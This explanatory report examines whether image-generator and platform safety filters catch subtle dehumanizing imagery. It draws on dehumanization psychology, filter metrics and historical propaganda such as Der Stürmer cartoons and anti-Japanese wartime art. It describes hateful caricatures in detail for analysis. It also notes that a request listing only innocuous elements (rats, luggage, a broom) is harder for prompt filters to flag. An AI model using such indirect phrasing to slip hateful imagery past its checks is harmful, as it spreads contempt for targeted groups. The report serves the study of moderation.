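# Can Safety Filters Detect Subtle Dehumanization in Generated Imagery?

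## What is dehumanizing imagery, and what is a safety filter?

Dehumanizing imagery portrays people as less than fully human, most familiarly as animals. A safety filter is an automatic check that can stop such a picture, either inside the image generator or on the platform where someone posts it. For example, a cartoon might show rats with suitcases coming in under the back door of a tidy kitchen at night, while a man in pyjamas stands by the stove with a broom.

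Each element of the cartoon could appear in a children's book, but together they liken immigrants to an infestation. The cartoon contains no slurs, hate symbols or violence, so a list of banned words and symbols would let it through. Do the filters that companies now run on image generators and platforms catch it?

In *AnimalFarm*, a study of hateful pictures with animal characters, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) attribute the hateful meaning to the characters and to their setting, clothing, props and interactions. They argue that a scene stays hateful whether it shows people or animals, as long as the stereotyped framing remains recognizable. A filter would therefore have to judge how the parts of a picture relate to one another and have some outside knowledge, for instance that a suitcase can stand for migration.

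### Two ways of denying humanity

Scholars had applied the word "dehumanization" to everything from genocidal propaganda to standardized school tests before the psychologist Nick Haslam tried to define it in *Dehumanization* (2006). Haslam argued that we can't say what a dehumanized person is denied without first saying what "human" means, and that "human" has two senses. Uniquely human traits, such as refinement, self-control, moral sensibility and higher thought, separate people from other animals. Human nature consists of traits typical of people, whether or not animals share them, such as emotion, warmth, curiosity and a will of one's own. Haslam compares these traits to wings, which are typical of birds but don't reliably distinguish them from other creatures. In three studies, Haslam and co-workers asked people to rate personality traits on both scales. The two sets of ratings were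 either uncorrelated or negatively correlated, which is decent evidence that people hold two separate ideas of what is human.

Each sense of humanness has its own form of dehumanization. What Haslam calls the animalistic form denies people uniquely human traits, making them look like animals, coarse and driven by appetite, as in the kitchen cartoon. It usually involves disgust and contempt, and usually occurs in hostility between ethnic groups. The mechanistic form denies people human nature, making them look like cold, rigid, interchangeable objects or machines. A drawing of office workers as identical cogs would be mechanistic. Haslam finds this form mostly in writing about medicine and technology, and it goes with indifference. One picture can do both, since the two senses vary independently.

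Vermin framing, the portrayal of people as rats, insects, parasites or other pests to be removed, is an example of the animalistic form. Haslam's examples of that form include "filthy vermin who contaminate and corrupt". *Intergroup metaphors* (Haslam, Holland and Stratemeyer, 2016) reviews a study of forty common animal metaphors in English. The main predictors of how offensive people found a metaphor were how much they disliked the animal and how far the comparison implied that its target was less than human. These two factors were only weakly related, so the review distinguishes a disgust type (rats, leeches), which attributes a reviled property of the animal to the person, from a degradation type (apes, dogs), which places the person lower in a hierarchy. Simianization, the portrayal of people as apes or monkeys, belongs to the degradation type. The distinction matters for filters because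 a detector could learn to recognize one type and miss the other.

Filth framing surrounds people with dirt, waste or disease so that disgust attaches to them, even if their bodies look entirely human. It is still animalistic because, as Haslam argues from research on disgust, death and excretion are among the things that disgust people most basically, and they also remind people that humans are animals. *A framework for the computational linguistic analysis of dehumanization* (Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky, 2020) also treats moral disgust and vermin metaphors as separate components, alongside negative evaluation and the denial of agency (the capacity to feel, act and think). It measures these in newspaper prose, using word lists and statistics of word use. No method this convenient exists for a picture of people standing in rubbish, which may be propaganda or a news photograph of a slum.

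### Two meanings of "subtle"

When psychologists call dehumanization "subtle", they usually mean infrahumanization, the tendency to grant an outgroup fewer uniquely human emotions than one's own group. This differs from the sense that matters for filters. In a typical experiment, participants see a list that mixes secondary emotions, which people regard as uniquely human (remorse, guilt), with primary emotions, which people think other species share (fear, anger). They then say how characteristic each emotion is of their own group and of another. Researchers count it as infrahumanization if participants reserve the secondary emotions, including the unpleasant ones, for their own group. Haslam calls the effect subtle because it doesn't require likening anyone to an animal.

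Researchers dispute how much of this effect is real. In *To what extent is research on infrahumanization confounded by intergroup preference?*, Bunce, Eggleston and colleagues (2025) collected the emotion words from 152 studies and had 600 people rate 250 such words. Each person used one of three scales: how uniquely human the emotion is, how pleasant it is to feel, or how kind a person who often feels it is likely to be. In 79.6% of the studies, the "uniquely human" emotions were also the ones associated with kinder people. Participants in those studies may have attributed these emotions to their own group because they saw it as kinder, rather than more human. Bunce and colleagues do not conclude that the theory is false, but most of the experiments behind it cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

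Filters have more difficulty with subtle dehumanization, which in this report means imagery in which the viewer must infer the target (the person or group that the picture demeans), the comparison, or both. The kitchen cartoon shows rats but no immigrants, and the viewer infers the immigrants from the luggage. A picture can also do the reverse, showing recognizable people in a scene that only suggests an infestation.

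An image can be subtle in one of these two senses but not the other. Enock and Over (2023), in *Animalistic slurs increase harm by changing perceptions of social desirability*, describe blatant dehumanization as explicitly comparing people with animals. The kitchen cartoon is about as blatant as that once a viewer has decoded it, and only its delivery is subtle. Findings about infrahumanization, sound or not, therefore tell us little about pictures of this kind, and the word "subtle" in a psychology paper doesn't mean the paper is relevant to them.

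### Insults, stereotypes and caricatures

Many insulting pictures do not dehumanize anyone, because calling someone bad does not deny that they are human. A poster that calls a minister a thief or a traitor still treats the minister as a person, since only people can be thieves or traitors.

This distinction is clearer in the definition than in the minds of an audience. Enock and Over had 208 people read invented voters' comments about two fictional political parties. The comments called one party rats, snakes, cockroaches and the like. The animal words did not lower participants' ratings of how far the party's members had uniquely human traits, but they did make the members seem less likeable. Vermin language may therefore work on its audience as a very strong insult. That would change the explanation of any harm it does, but filters could still use the definition, because a filter has to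 judge what a picture portrays, not what its viewers end up believing.

Stereotypes overlap with dehumanization more than insults do. A stereotype attaches a trait, sometimes a flattering or trivial one, to a whole group. It becomes dehumanizing, on Haslam's account, when it denies the group one of the two kinds of humanness. This affects how to read the main benchmark in the area, for which Chu and colleagues collected scenes with hateful stereotypes, power hierarchies or degrading treatment and had generators redraw them with cats, rabbits, foxes, pigs and a collectible toy character called Labubu. A rabbit in a racist scene stands in for a person, and rabbits are not usually seen as pests. The benchmark therefore covers hateful pictures whose target must be inferred, which include vermin framing but also much else.

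Caricature exaggerates a face or body, and politicians of every party are drawn this way. It becomes dehumanizing when it makes the person look like an animal. Haslam notes that artists have long drawn ethnic outsiders like this. But even a direct animal comparison may be harmless. Haslam and colleagues give the examples of lovers' pet names, "eagle eyes" and the mascots that sports fans adopt with pride. They also describe an experiment with 24 versions of a scene in which one person calls another by an animal's name. People found the name more offensive when the tone was hostile, when the target belonged to another group and when the target was a woman. A filter that reacts only to the animal will get many of these cases wrong, flagging harmless comparisons and missing offensive ones.

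### Where a check can stop the picture

When someone asks a commercial image generator for the kitchen cartoon, a prompt filter first checks the request, before any image exists. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, published in September 2026, describes two such layers. A language model compares the request with policy and can refuse it, and a separate monitor then examines all the text and any uploaded images that reach the image tool. The cartoon is far easier for these layers to detect if the user states its intended meaning than if the request describes only a kitchen, rats, luggage and a broom.

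The generator may also decline the request itself or draw something tamer than the user wanted. The second outcome is common. In OpenAI's automated test of GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two new models the card covers, 87.7% of prompts written to produce hateful images ended in a picture that the test counted as safe. The company's checks blocked another 11.9%, and 0.36% ended in a violating picture that no check would have stopped. These are good figures for hate in general, but they depend on automated labels, which OpenAI concedes may contain errors. If the labelling system labelled the kitchen cartoon safe, the cartoon would count toward the 87.7%.

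The output classifier comes next, and it scores the finished image against categories of harm before the user sees it. OpenAI uses the same monitor here as for the inputs. This monitor is a guard model, which is a vision-language model (one that takes images and text as input and answers in text) trained to judge content against a safety policy. The output classifier is the first check applied to the actual composition, including the positions of the rats, the door and the broom.

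A user can then post the picture anywhere, and people who run a freely downloadable generator on their own computers may have skipped all the earlier checks. Platforms check the picture again, usually without the prompt. Meta says that on Facebook and Instagram its technology finds and removes the vast majority of violating content before anyone reports it. Human review is the last stage. According to Meta's *How review teams work*, people step in where the technology misses something or needs more input, and one reason to send them a post is that its imagery is "too context-dependent". The kitchen cartoon fits that description well. But Meta orders the reviewers' queue by severity, by how fast a post is spreading and by how likely it is to violate the rules. A picture that the software classifies as a joke about rats will presumably score low on likelihood, and may never reach a reviewer.

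That final stage is also shrinking. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in June that AI already did half of Meta's content review. The plan was narrower than that headline suggests. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026), citing the Financial Times, put the target at more than 90% of the review workload by the end of the year, and only for specific content formats. By late November, Meta employees were complaining that the AI systems missed nuance and that some teams had lost a third to a half of their staff, according to Guardian reporting relayed in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Meta answered that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans and find 10% more violations. The employees and Meta could both be right, because an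 average over all violations can improve while results on a rare and difficult kind get worse.

### Four numbers for judging a filter

Imagine 1,000 pictures, of which 100 are dehumanizing, and a filter that flags 80 of them.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dehumanizing | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Harmless | 20 | 880 | 900 |

Recall is the share of harmful pictures that the filter flags: 60 of 100, or 60%. Precision is the share of flagged pictures that really are harmful: 60 of 80, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless pictures that the filter flags by mistake, here 20 of 900, or about 2.2%. The F1 score combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean:

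$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.60}{0.75 + 0.60} \approx 0.67$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a filter can't get a high F1 score by doing well on only one of them. A filter that flagged all 1,000 pictures would have perfect recall, but its precision would be 10% and its F1 score only 0.18. Recall therefore means little on its own. Chu and colleagues still report only recall for their main set of 4,370 images, because every image in it is hateful and a false alarm is impossible.

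Precision and F1 also depend on how common harmful pictures are, and they usually make up a much larger share of a test set than of a platform's uploads. If the same filter screened a million uploads, 100 of them dehumanizing, it would still catch 60, but it would also flag some 22,000 harmless ones, and its precision would drop below 0.3%. Even an excellent detector loses precision when harmful pictures are rare. Chu and colleagues built one that missed 255 of 3,495 hateful images and wrongly flagged 3 of 3,650 harmless ones, for a recall of 92.7%, a false-positive rate of 0.08% and an F1 score of 0.962. At those rates, the same million uploads would yield about 93 correct flags and 820 false ones.

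The real number of false alarms could well be higher, because the harmless images in that test mostly showed everyday, positive or neutral scenes. Probably few were hard negatives, which are harmless pictures that closely resemble harmful ones, such as a satirical cartoon or a museum's display of old propaganda.

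## How have propaganda pictures tied people to animals, vermin and filth?

In December 1927 the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* ran a cover cartoon of a man pumping poison gas under an oak tree. Dead rats lie around the trunk, labeled "stock exchanges", "the press" and "trusts". The caption reads, "When the vermin are dead, the German oak will flourish once more." According to *Caricatures from Der Stürmer*, in Calvin University's German Propaganda Archive, the rats represent Jews. Neither the labels nor the caption mentions Jews, but readers of a paper that had attacked them since 1923 could work out the meaning.

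Old propaganda is useful for studying filters because its makers' intentions are rarely in doubt, so we can identify which parts of a picture compare people to animals, vermin or filth. Propagandists have made this comparison in at least six ways, often combining several. The 1927 cartoon combines labels, extermination, and animals that stand in for people.

### How a picture makes a comparison

Pictures have no equivalent of the words "is" and "is like", which a sentence can use to equate or compare two things, so Forceville (2023), in *When is something a pictorial metaphor?*, prefers to say that a picture invites a metaphor, strongly or weakly. Forceville, who works mainly on advertisements, calls the thing a metaphor describes the target, and the thing whose qualities it borrows the source. In a dehumanizing picture, the source is the rat, louse or ape.

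Forceville distinguishes four types of pictorial metaphor. A hybrid metaphor merges target and source into one physically impossible object, like the musical notes with computer parts for heads in an Intel advertisement. A contextual metaphor shows one of the two in surroundings that suggest the other, like a packet of Lucky Strike in a soap dish among drops of water and bathroom tiles. A pictorial simile shows both things whole, side by side. In an integrated metaphor, the target has a physically possible shape that resembles the source, like a coffee machine that looks like a butler because it has a bent back and a tray for cups. Forceville calls a metaphor multimodal when words supply the target or the source.

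| Construction | Documented example | Nearest type |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion of human and animal | An octopus with the head of Japan's prime minister (US, 1944) | Hybrid |
| Animal standing in for the group | A monkey gathering coconuts, for Japan (UK, 1942) | Contextual, but with the source on show |
| Juxtaposition or film cutting | Rats, then Jewish men in Warsaw (Germany, 1940) | Simile |
| Setting of dirt, drains or swarms | Footage from Polish ghettos (Germany, 1940) | Contextual |
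| Treatment such as caging, hunting or extermination | A soldier on all fours in a rifle sight (US, Second World War) | Contextual or integrated |
| Caption that supplies the target | A worm in an apple (Germany, 1931) | Multimodal |

The match is loose. As Forceville warns in *From pictorial to multimodal metaphor* (2023), one picture often has features of several types.

### Fusing a person with an animal

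The cover of a 1944 American comic book shows a Marine turning a flamethrower on an octopus with the head of Tōjō Hideki, Japan's prime minister for most of the Pacific War. *Dehumanizacja przeciwnika w wojnie w Azji i na Pacyfiku* (Puchalska, 2024), a Polish study of how each side in that war dehumanized the other, also describes a December 1942 cover of *Collier's* magazine showing a bat in uniform, with a yellow face and fangs, holding a bomb.

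Viewers can hardly miss a picture that fuses a person with an animal, because no such creature exists. To understand the insult, they must also recognize the face and know what the animal stands for. Wartime cartoonists often used an octopus to represent a country that seizes its neighbours' land. A picture of an octopus or a general is harmless on its own.

Forceville's study of advertisements suggests why fusion appeals to propagandists. Reviewing eleven hybrids, he found that advertisers avoid visibly merging their own physical product with something alien, presumably because the product would look damaged, but are more willing to do this to a competitor. The London Underground, for instance, attacked the car with a cross between a parking meter and a skeleton.

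But a fused body need not be an insult, or even a metaphor. A French government warning about forest fires joined a tree to a matchstick, and Forceville points out that it makes no sense to read the tree as a match. Other fusions are insulting only to people who know the local folklore. In January 1942 the Japanese cartoonist Kondo Hidezo gave a pious-looking Winston Churchill the hindquarters of a badger. John Dower's *War Without Mercy* (1986) explains that Kondo was using familiar folk idioms about deceptive appearances, in which the badger is cunning. A British viewer would probably have found the drawing strange rather than insulting.

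### Letting an animal stand in for the group

In March 1942 the British cartoonist David Low drew Japan as a monkey hanging by its tail, holding an armful of coconuts and reaching for more, which represented India and Australia. *The New York Times* reprinted the drawing on the front page of its book review. Dower found that monkeys and apes were the most common caricature of the Japanese in Britain and America, appearing in conservative and liberal publications, both popular and highbrow.

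Someone who knew nothing about the war would see only a greedy monkey in Low's cartoon. Cartoonists often added something human to show that the animals stood for people. A monkey that Low drew in July 1941 wears glasses and clutches a dagger, and the monkeys in a *Punch* cartoon of January 1942 swing through the jungle with helmets and rifles. The suitcases in the kitchen cartoon serve the same purpose.

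Propagandists routinely show the source of a metaphor and leave out its target. Advertisers rarely do this, since they want to show the product. Forceville knew of only one contextual metaphor in advertising that left out the target, a Dunlop advertisement that showed lifebuoys but no tyres.

Human props can also make an animal look more innocent. Forceville observes that in the worlds of Aesop and Disney, we stop noticing that the animals stand for people and accept them as characters in their own right. A rat with a suitcase could come from such a world. Viewers usually rely on genre to interpret the picture, so they read the same rat differently in a picture book than on a political party's leaflet.

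A list of suspicious animals wouldn't solve the problem either, because propaganda has used many different ones. Besides rats, *Der Stürmer* used a worm in 1931 and snakes in 1934 and 1935 (*Caricatures from Der Stürmer*, second set, German Propaganda Archive). A children's book from the same publisher likened Jews to hyenas, locusts, bedbugs, tapeworms and bacteria, among others. According to the archive, three of the book's stories end with calls to kill Jews.

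### Setting people beside animals

The best-known pairing of people with vermin is in *Der ewige Jude* ("The Eternal Jew"), a supposed documentary that the Nazi propaganda ministry commissioned in 1940. *Anti-Jewish propaganda film*, a catalogue entry from the European Holocaust Research Infrastructure (EHRI), describes the sequence shot by shot. An animated map of rats spreading from Asia echoes a map of Jewish migration. Rats then crawl in grain sacks, come out of a drain and run towards the camera. The narrator lists the diseases they carry and calls them "no different from the Jews among mankind". Close-ups of Jewish men in Warsaw follow.

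On this description, no single shot contains both a rat and a Jew. The comparison depends on the order of the shots and on the narration, so someone who saw only stills would see pests, maps and men's faces. Audiences at the time had a lot of guidance about the intended meaning. The Nazi Party's monthly for propagandists subtitled its review "The Film of a 2000-Year Rat Migration", in the German Propaganda Archive's translation, *A Nazi review of "The Eternal Jew"*.

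A picture can link people to animals by putting them in the same scene. Late in 1942 *The New Yorker* printed a cartoon of white riflemen lying in a jungle, with both monkeys and Japanese snipers in the trees. One soldier warns another to shoot only the ones in uniform. The snipers are human, and monkeys do live in jungles, so most of the insult comes from the joke that only the uniforms tell them apart.

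In language, a simile is more explicit than a metaphor because it contains a word such as "like". Forceville thinks the reverse is true of pictures, because a hybrid of two things is obviously artificial, while two whole things can stand side by side without looking contrived. An official photograph from around 1961 shows Prince Bernhard of the Netherlands beside a white poodle. Forceville suggests that a committed anti-monarchist could see the prince as a pampered pet, though the photographer surely did not intend this. Both halves of a juxtaposition are ordinary, and the viewer has to judge whether the maker meant anything by putting them together.

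### Dirt, drains and swarms

The drain and the grain sacks in *Der ewige Jude* give the comparison with rats a setting, and a setting of this kind can also demean people when no rats are shown. Crews attached to the German military filmed Jews in the Warsaw and Lodz ghettos for the production, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's article *Der ewige Jude*. The aim was to disgust the German public, according to GHDI, an online collection of German historical documents and images. The Nazi Party's reviewer praised the film for its "genuine material taken from real life" and wrote of "the filthy ghettos of the East".

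Much of the footage was real, as the reviewer said. To recognize that it presents people as filthy, a viewer needs to know who chose the shots or what the narrator says over them.

The film-makers also tried to make viewers feel disgust at people with no dirt around them. Studio shots show six young Jewish men first with beards and traditional clothing, then clean-shaven in European clothes. The museum calls such scenes "unmasking" and says they were meant to show Germans that the Jews in their own neighbourhoods were no different from those in the ghettos. A viewer who accepted this could feel the same disgust at a plain portrait of a man in a suit.

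A picture can present people as a swarm without showing animals. Puchalska cites a wartime drawing by Dr. Seuss, the children's author, in which a crowd of identical men in glasses collect packages of explosives on the American West Coast. A viewer who does not know that the men represent Japanese Americans, and that the drawing treats the whole community as saboteurs, sees only people picking up parcels. The drawing arguably fits Haslam's mechanistic form of dehumanization better than the animalistic one, because the men are interchangeable. But Western writers of the time also compared the Japanese to bees and ants, as Dower shows, so the two forms were close in practice.

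### Cages, hunts and extermination

Propagandists can also leave the body human but put the person in an animal's place. Dower describes a wartime advertisement for telescopic sights, headed "Rack up another one", in which a Japanese soldier crouches on his hands and knees with the cross hairs fixed behind his shoulder. Deer hunters aim behind the shoulder, so a reader who hunted would have seen that the soldier was being shown as game. Someone who had never hunted might see violence but miss the comparison. Violence and dehumanization are therefore different things for a filter to look for, even when one picture contains both.

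When an animal represents the target, how the animal is treated makes the hostility much clearer. In June 1942, New York's largest parade to date included a float called "Tokyo: We Are Coming", which showed an American eagle leading bombers down on a herd of yellow rats. The press reported that the crowd "loved it".

In March 1945, *Leatherneck*, a monthly for US Marines, printed "Louseous Japanicas", a drawing of an insect with slanted eyes and protruding teeth. It was the last in a comic series about the afflictions of service in the Pacific. The accompanying text gave the Marines the task of extermination, recommended flamethrowers, and called for the annihilation of the "breeding grounds around the Tokyo area". That same month, the United States began low-level incendiary bombing of Japanese cities. Dower argues that imagery like this made mass killing easier, though the timing can't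 establish that.

Hunting, pest control and zoo cages are common subjects for harmless pictures. Even a picture that shows people in an animal's place may be meant to defend them. During World War II, the American government held Japanese Americans in converted stables at the Santa Anita racetrack, four days after the horses had left. A photograph of a family in one of those stalls would document an injustice, although it would contain most of the elements a propagandist needs. Satirists have also used images of pest extermination to condemn killing. In a Dutch illustration of May 1915, Germania, a woman who represents Germany, sprinkles what looks like insect powder over tiny soldiers. The powder is chlorine, which the German army was then using as a weapon.

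### Captions that supply the target

*The American Legion Magazine* ran a cartoon of monkeys in a zoo who had put up a sign that read "Any similarity between us and the Japs is purely coincidental." Only the sign connects the monkeys to Japanese people. A November 1931 cover of *Der Stürmer* also relied on words. It showed a worm labeled "Jewish scandals" and an apple labeled "the German economy".

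A symbol can replace the words, as on a 1939 page from the same newspaper, where a snake marked with Jewish stars threatens a naked woman. The page later became evidence at the Nuremberg trials, according to FCIT's *Nazi Propaganda Illustrations*, a teaching collection at the University of South Florida.

Text can also liken people to animals when the picture itself does not. In February 1945 a chemical company ran an advertisement in *The New York Times* with an illustration of an American soldier using a flamethrower against Japanese defences and the heading "Clearing Out a Rat's Nest". The illustration is a battle scene, and only the heading likens the enemy to rats.

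Pictures like these are easy to understand for a viewer who can read the caption, because the words state the link outright. But a caption is easy to crop out, and the cropped picture may seem harmless to someone new to it while still being hateful to people who remember the original.

### The "Happy Merchant" without the vermin

The "Happy Merchant", one of the most influential antisemitic caricatures online, comes from a cartoon that showed the Jewish figure with an anti-Black caricature and explicitly compared both to rats and vermin. The figure later became famous without that comparison. The historian Uffa Jensen traces its history in a chapter of *Imagery of Hate Online* (Becker, Scheiber and Jensen, 2025). The cartoon appeared in a 1992 issue of *WAR*, the newsletter of the American neo-Nazi Tom Metzger. The cartoonist, almost certainly Nick Bougas, used the pseudonym A. Wyatt Mann.

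By July 2001 *WAR* was using the Jewish figure alone in an advertisement. The figure reached the web the same year, on an antisemitic bookselling site that placed it next to an English caricature from 1277. By May 2012 a user of the forum 4chan was calling the figure the "Happy Merchant".

Jensen sorts the marks that identify the figure as Jewish into religious dress and grooming (such as the beard), behaviour (the rubbing of the hands) and bodily features (including the hooked nose and the hump). Many people have beards and anyone may rub their hands, so these marks mean little until an artist combines them in one figure.

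Jensen accepts that a viewer who doesn't know the history of antisemitic stereotypes might not recognize the figure as a Jew, but doubts that anyone could find it attractive or trustworthy. This judgement seems plausible, though it isn't an experimental result. It implies that nearly everyone can see the hostility, even if they can't tell who the target is. The names that users gave the image made the target easier to recognize. An early file name contained the word "Jew", and "merchant" recalls the old slander of the deceitful Jewish trader.

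It is debatable whether the figure on its own still dehumanizes anyone. Greed and malice are human vices, which suggests an ordinary insult. But the distorted body seems designed to arouse disgust, which Haslam associates with the animalistic form of dehumanization. A filter that bans hateful stereotypes could remove the image either way. A filter that checked only for comparisons with animals would have caught the 1992 cartoon but missed the version that spread.

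### What archives can teach

Archives are much better evidence of how these pictures work than of how common they were, because curators and courts tend to keep the notorious cases. The German Propaganda Archive's curator knows of no Nazi image before the 1927 gas cartoon that suggests killing Jews with gas. But the curator's post, *A 1927 Nazi Caricature* (2013), notes that such calls for mass killing were not frequent in Nazi propaganda before 1933, so the cartoon is a poor guide to what an average reader saw in 1927.

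The Der Stürmer Archives, a searchable database, reduce this problem by including all of the newspaper's front-page cartoons, so a researcher could count how often each animal appears. But they cover only one newspaper, and an exceptionally crude one. Dower's examples come from a wider range of sources, including respectable magazines and advertisements, but he selected them to illustrate an argument.

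Archived pictures are also unusually easy to interpret because they come with a date, a translated caption and often a note that identifies the target. Someone who sees a new picture in a feed has none of this information, and neither does a filter that receives only the image.

A filter cannot learn a fixed meaning for each animal from the archives. The American eagle and the British lion are flattering symbols, and Japanese families celebrate Boys' Day with the carp. The humour scholar Christie Davies notes that apes, unlike snakes and spiders, can be benignly comic as well as savage. Wartime cartoonists occasionally drew Hitler as an ape too, but Dower argues that this lacked the racial meaning of drawing the Japanese as apes.

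The meaning can also change quickly. Western cartoonists drew the Japanese favourably during the First World War, when Japan was an ally, but by 1942 they were drawing them as apes. *Leatherneck*'s September 1945 cover, which celebrated Japan's surrender, still showed an ape, but as an irritated and rather charming pet.

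## Does dehumanizing imagery cause harm?

Dower's argument that wartime cartoons made mass killing easier is one version of a common view that dehumanizing pictures express contempt for their targets, change what viewers think of those people, and contribute to violence. The evidence that they express contempt is strong. The evidence on attitudes is decent but comes almost entirely from experiments with words, and the evidence on violence is mostly correlational.

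### How openly people rank others

A cartoon of immigrants as rats clearly expresses contempt, but it is less clear how many people hold such views and will admit to them. *The Ascent of Man* (Kteily, Bruneau and colleagues, 2015) measures this with a row of five silhouettes that runs from an ape-like ancestor to an upright modern human. Participants move a slider to show how "evolved" they consider the average member of a group, which gives a score from 0 to 100. The researchers subtract that score from the one participants give their own group.

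In the first study, 172 Americans placed Europeans and Japanese people about level with Americans. They placed Arabs 10.6 points lower on average and Muslims 14.0 points lower. The instructions might have encouraged the lower ratings, since participants read in them that some people "seem no different than lower animals". But another 96 Americans, who saw no instructions, still placed Muslims about 13 points below Americans. The ratings were also fairly stable. Among 57 people who rated Arabs twice, four months apart, their two scores correlated at 0.60.

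In a sample of 160 Americans, people who gave Arabs low ratings tended to be more opposed to Arab immigration, donate less to civilian victims of drone strikes, and be more willing to support torture or the bombing of a whole country that harboured terrorists. Some of this is ordinary prejudice. When the researchers controlled for prejudice, the ratings still predicted four of the seven outcomes, at least marginally, including views on immigration and donations but not support for torture or bombing.

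Bruneau and Kteily (2017) found a similar pattern when they surveyed 521 Israelis and 354 Palestinians during the 2014 Gaza war. Each side dehumanized the other to an extreme and comparable degree, and on both sides dehumanization predicted hostility even after the researchers accounted for political ideology.

In *Denying humanity*, Bruneau, Jacoby and colleagues (2018) tested whether the slider only measures dislike by scanning people's brains while they judged ten groups, including Europeans, Muslims and rats. Participants' brain activity was different when they rated how evolved a group was than when they rated how much they disliked it. This suggests that people treat the two questions differently, but not that a low rating leads to harm.

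### Do people really see the targets as less than human?

The psychologist Harriet Over accepts that propaganda depicting people as vermin is deeply offensive. But in *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis*, Over (2021) doubts that such propaganda shows that people see its targets as less than human, or that seeing them this way is what puts them in danger.

Propagandists often attribute to their targets traits that only people have. Nazi writers accused Jews of cunning, malice and treachery, often in the same texts where they called them vermin. In a 1939 piece, Hermann Esser called Jews weeds, parasites and worms, but also swindlers, thieves and deceivers. Only people can be swindlers, so Over concludes that the writers at least implicitly saw their targets as human.

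People also compare groups they favour to animals, even reviled animals. Hutu propagandists in Rwanda called Tutsis snakes, but American revolutionaries represented themselves as a rattlesnake on a flag.

Over questions the laboratory evidence too. People who associate a group with apes need not think that its members resemble apes, just as a rat that has learned to associate a grey square with food doesn't try to eat the square. Over also argues that Haslam's list of human traits leans towards admirable ones because the participants compared humans with other species. If they had compared humans with angels, they might have listed greed, jealousy and spite.

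Killers often humiliate their victims or murder them in public as a warning to others. It would make no sense to treat rats this way. Lynch mobs in the United States claimed to be punishing the guilty, and only a person can be guilty. People also take great care of pets and pandas without thinking they are human.

Over argues that propagandists who keep pairing a group with lice or disease teach their audience to dislike it, whether or not the audience believes the group is less human. Words like "criminal" or "enemy" could have the same effect. The choice of animal also suggests how to treat the group, such as putting them to work like oxen or exterminating them like cockroaches. "Louse" is an efficient insult because it presents a group as threatening, contaminating, low in status and all alike, whereas "dolphin" lacks these associations and would just seem odd.

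Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021) reply in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization* that Over's version of the theory is a straw man. They argue that psychologists treat dehumanization as a matter of degree, so a person can seem less human than others while still obviously being a person. On this view, a propagandist can call people cunning and still dehumanize them, and it doesn't matter that some animals are loved. They regard spite and disloyalty mainly as moral judgements, not as markers of humanness. They also point out that dehumanization and dislike correlate only moderately.

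In *Falsifying the dehumanisation hypothesis*, Over replies that proponents of such a flexible theory need to specify what would prove it wrong. Researchers have reported dehumanization of cyclists, artists, doctors and people with wide faces. If dehumanization affects only some groups, some of the time, and only sometimes leads to harm, almost any result will fit the theory. Over also repeats that seeing a group as less than human is neither necessary nor sufficient for hurting its members.

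In the test the answer proposes, people who dehumanize a group should attribute fewer human traits of every kind to it, including unpleasant ones such as spite, while people who merely dislike the group should attribute fewer pleasant traits and more unpleasant ones. For propaganda, Over suggests that researchers commit to a method in advance and then count both the animal comparisons and the insults that apply only to humans.

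Tests of the trait question have given conflicting results. *Dehumanization after all* (Vaes, 2023) discusses earlier experiments that found no significant dehumanization of outgroups, and warns against relying on a small, fixed set of traits. Vaes's two studies used a different method and found an effect beyond dislike. But another paper, *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions*, reports the finding stated in its title.

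Over is probably right that we can't infer a propagandist's beliefs from an animal metaphor, since the same writer may call people lice in one line and traitors in the next. But such mixtures don't refute a theory about degrees of humanness. Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2021), in *Commentary on Over (2020)*, also take a middle position, calling the challenges exaggerated but some of the points well taken. Neither side denies that likening people to vermin expresses contempt, but they disagree about whether the contempt includes a belief that the targets are less human.

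### Can a comparison change attitudes?

The best-known experiment on this question concerns simianization. Goff, Eberhardt and colleagues (2008), in *Not Yet Human*, flashed words at 115 White male students too briefly for them to notice. Some students got words for apes and others got words for big cats. They all then watched a two-minute video of police officers beating a suspect, whom a mug shot had identified as either Black or White, and answered questions about how justified the violence was. Their average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, were as follows:

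| | Ape words | Big-cat words |
|---|---|---|
| Black suspect | 3.88 | 2.90 |
| White suspect | 2.86 | 3.13 |

The ape words raised approval of the beating by almost a full point, but only when the students believed the suspect was Black. Big cats made a good comparison because people associate them with violence and with Africa even more than they do apes, so neither association can easily explain the result. The students had taken a test of implicit prejudice against Black people at least a day earlier, and their scores made no difference to the effect.

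This result needs replication. Each condition had only about 29 students, all White men at one university, and no one seems to have published a direct repeat of the experiment. The result is also narrow, because the researchers activated an association the students already had and measured one judgement soon afterwards. They did not test whether propaganda can create such an association, or how long its effects last.

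The students may not have known they had the association. In another of the studies, 65 White male students were quicker to pair stereotypically Black names with apes than with big cats. Yet only 9% said they knew of a stereotype that Black people are like apes, while 94% knew of the stereotype that Black people are violent. If so, a picture that hints at the comparison could affect viewers who could not explain the hint.

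But these experiments used words, and an image filter evaluates pictures. In an earlier study, Goff and colleagues flashed Black faces, White faces or a meaningless drawing at 121 male students, about half of them White. The students then tried to identify animals in drawings that slowly became clearer, and those who had been shown Black faces recognized apes sooner. This shows that the students already associated Black faces with apes, but it doesn't show how a demeaning picture affects its viewers.

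In a 2006 brain-imaging study by Harris and Fiske, which Over discusses, people who looked at images of homeless people and drug addicts showed less activity in regions involved in thinking about other minds. Many viewers already looked down on these groups, so the study doesn't establish whether dehumanizing pictures produce such a response. The silhouettes in Kteily and colleagues' scale are also pictures, but participants use them to report an attitude they already have. None of these researchers compared the effects of a dehumanizing picture with those of a merely insulting one.

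The most useful evidence on changing attitudes is Enock and Over's experiment, in which describing members of an invented party with vermin words made them less likeable. Readers could not have had an opinion of the party beforehand, so any dislike had to come from what they read. A cartoon showing the party's members as rats would probably have a similar effect, but that is an extrapolation from text.

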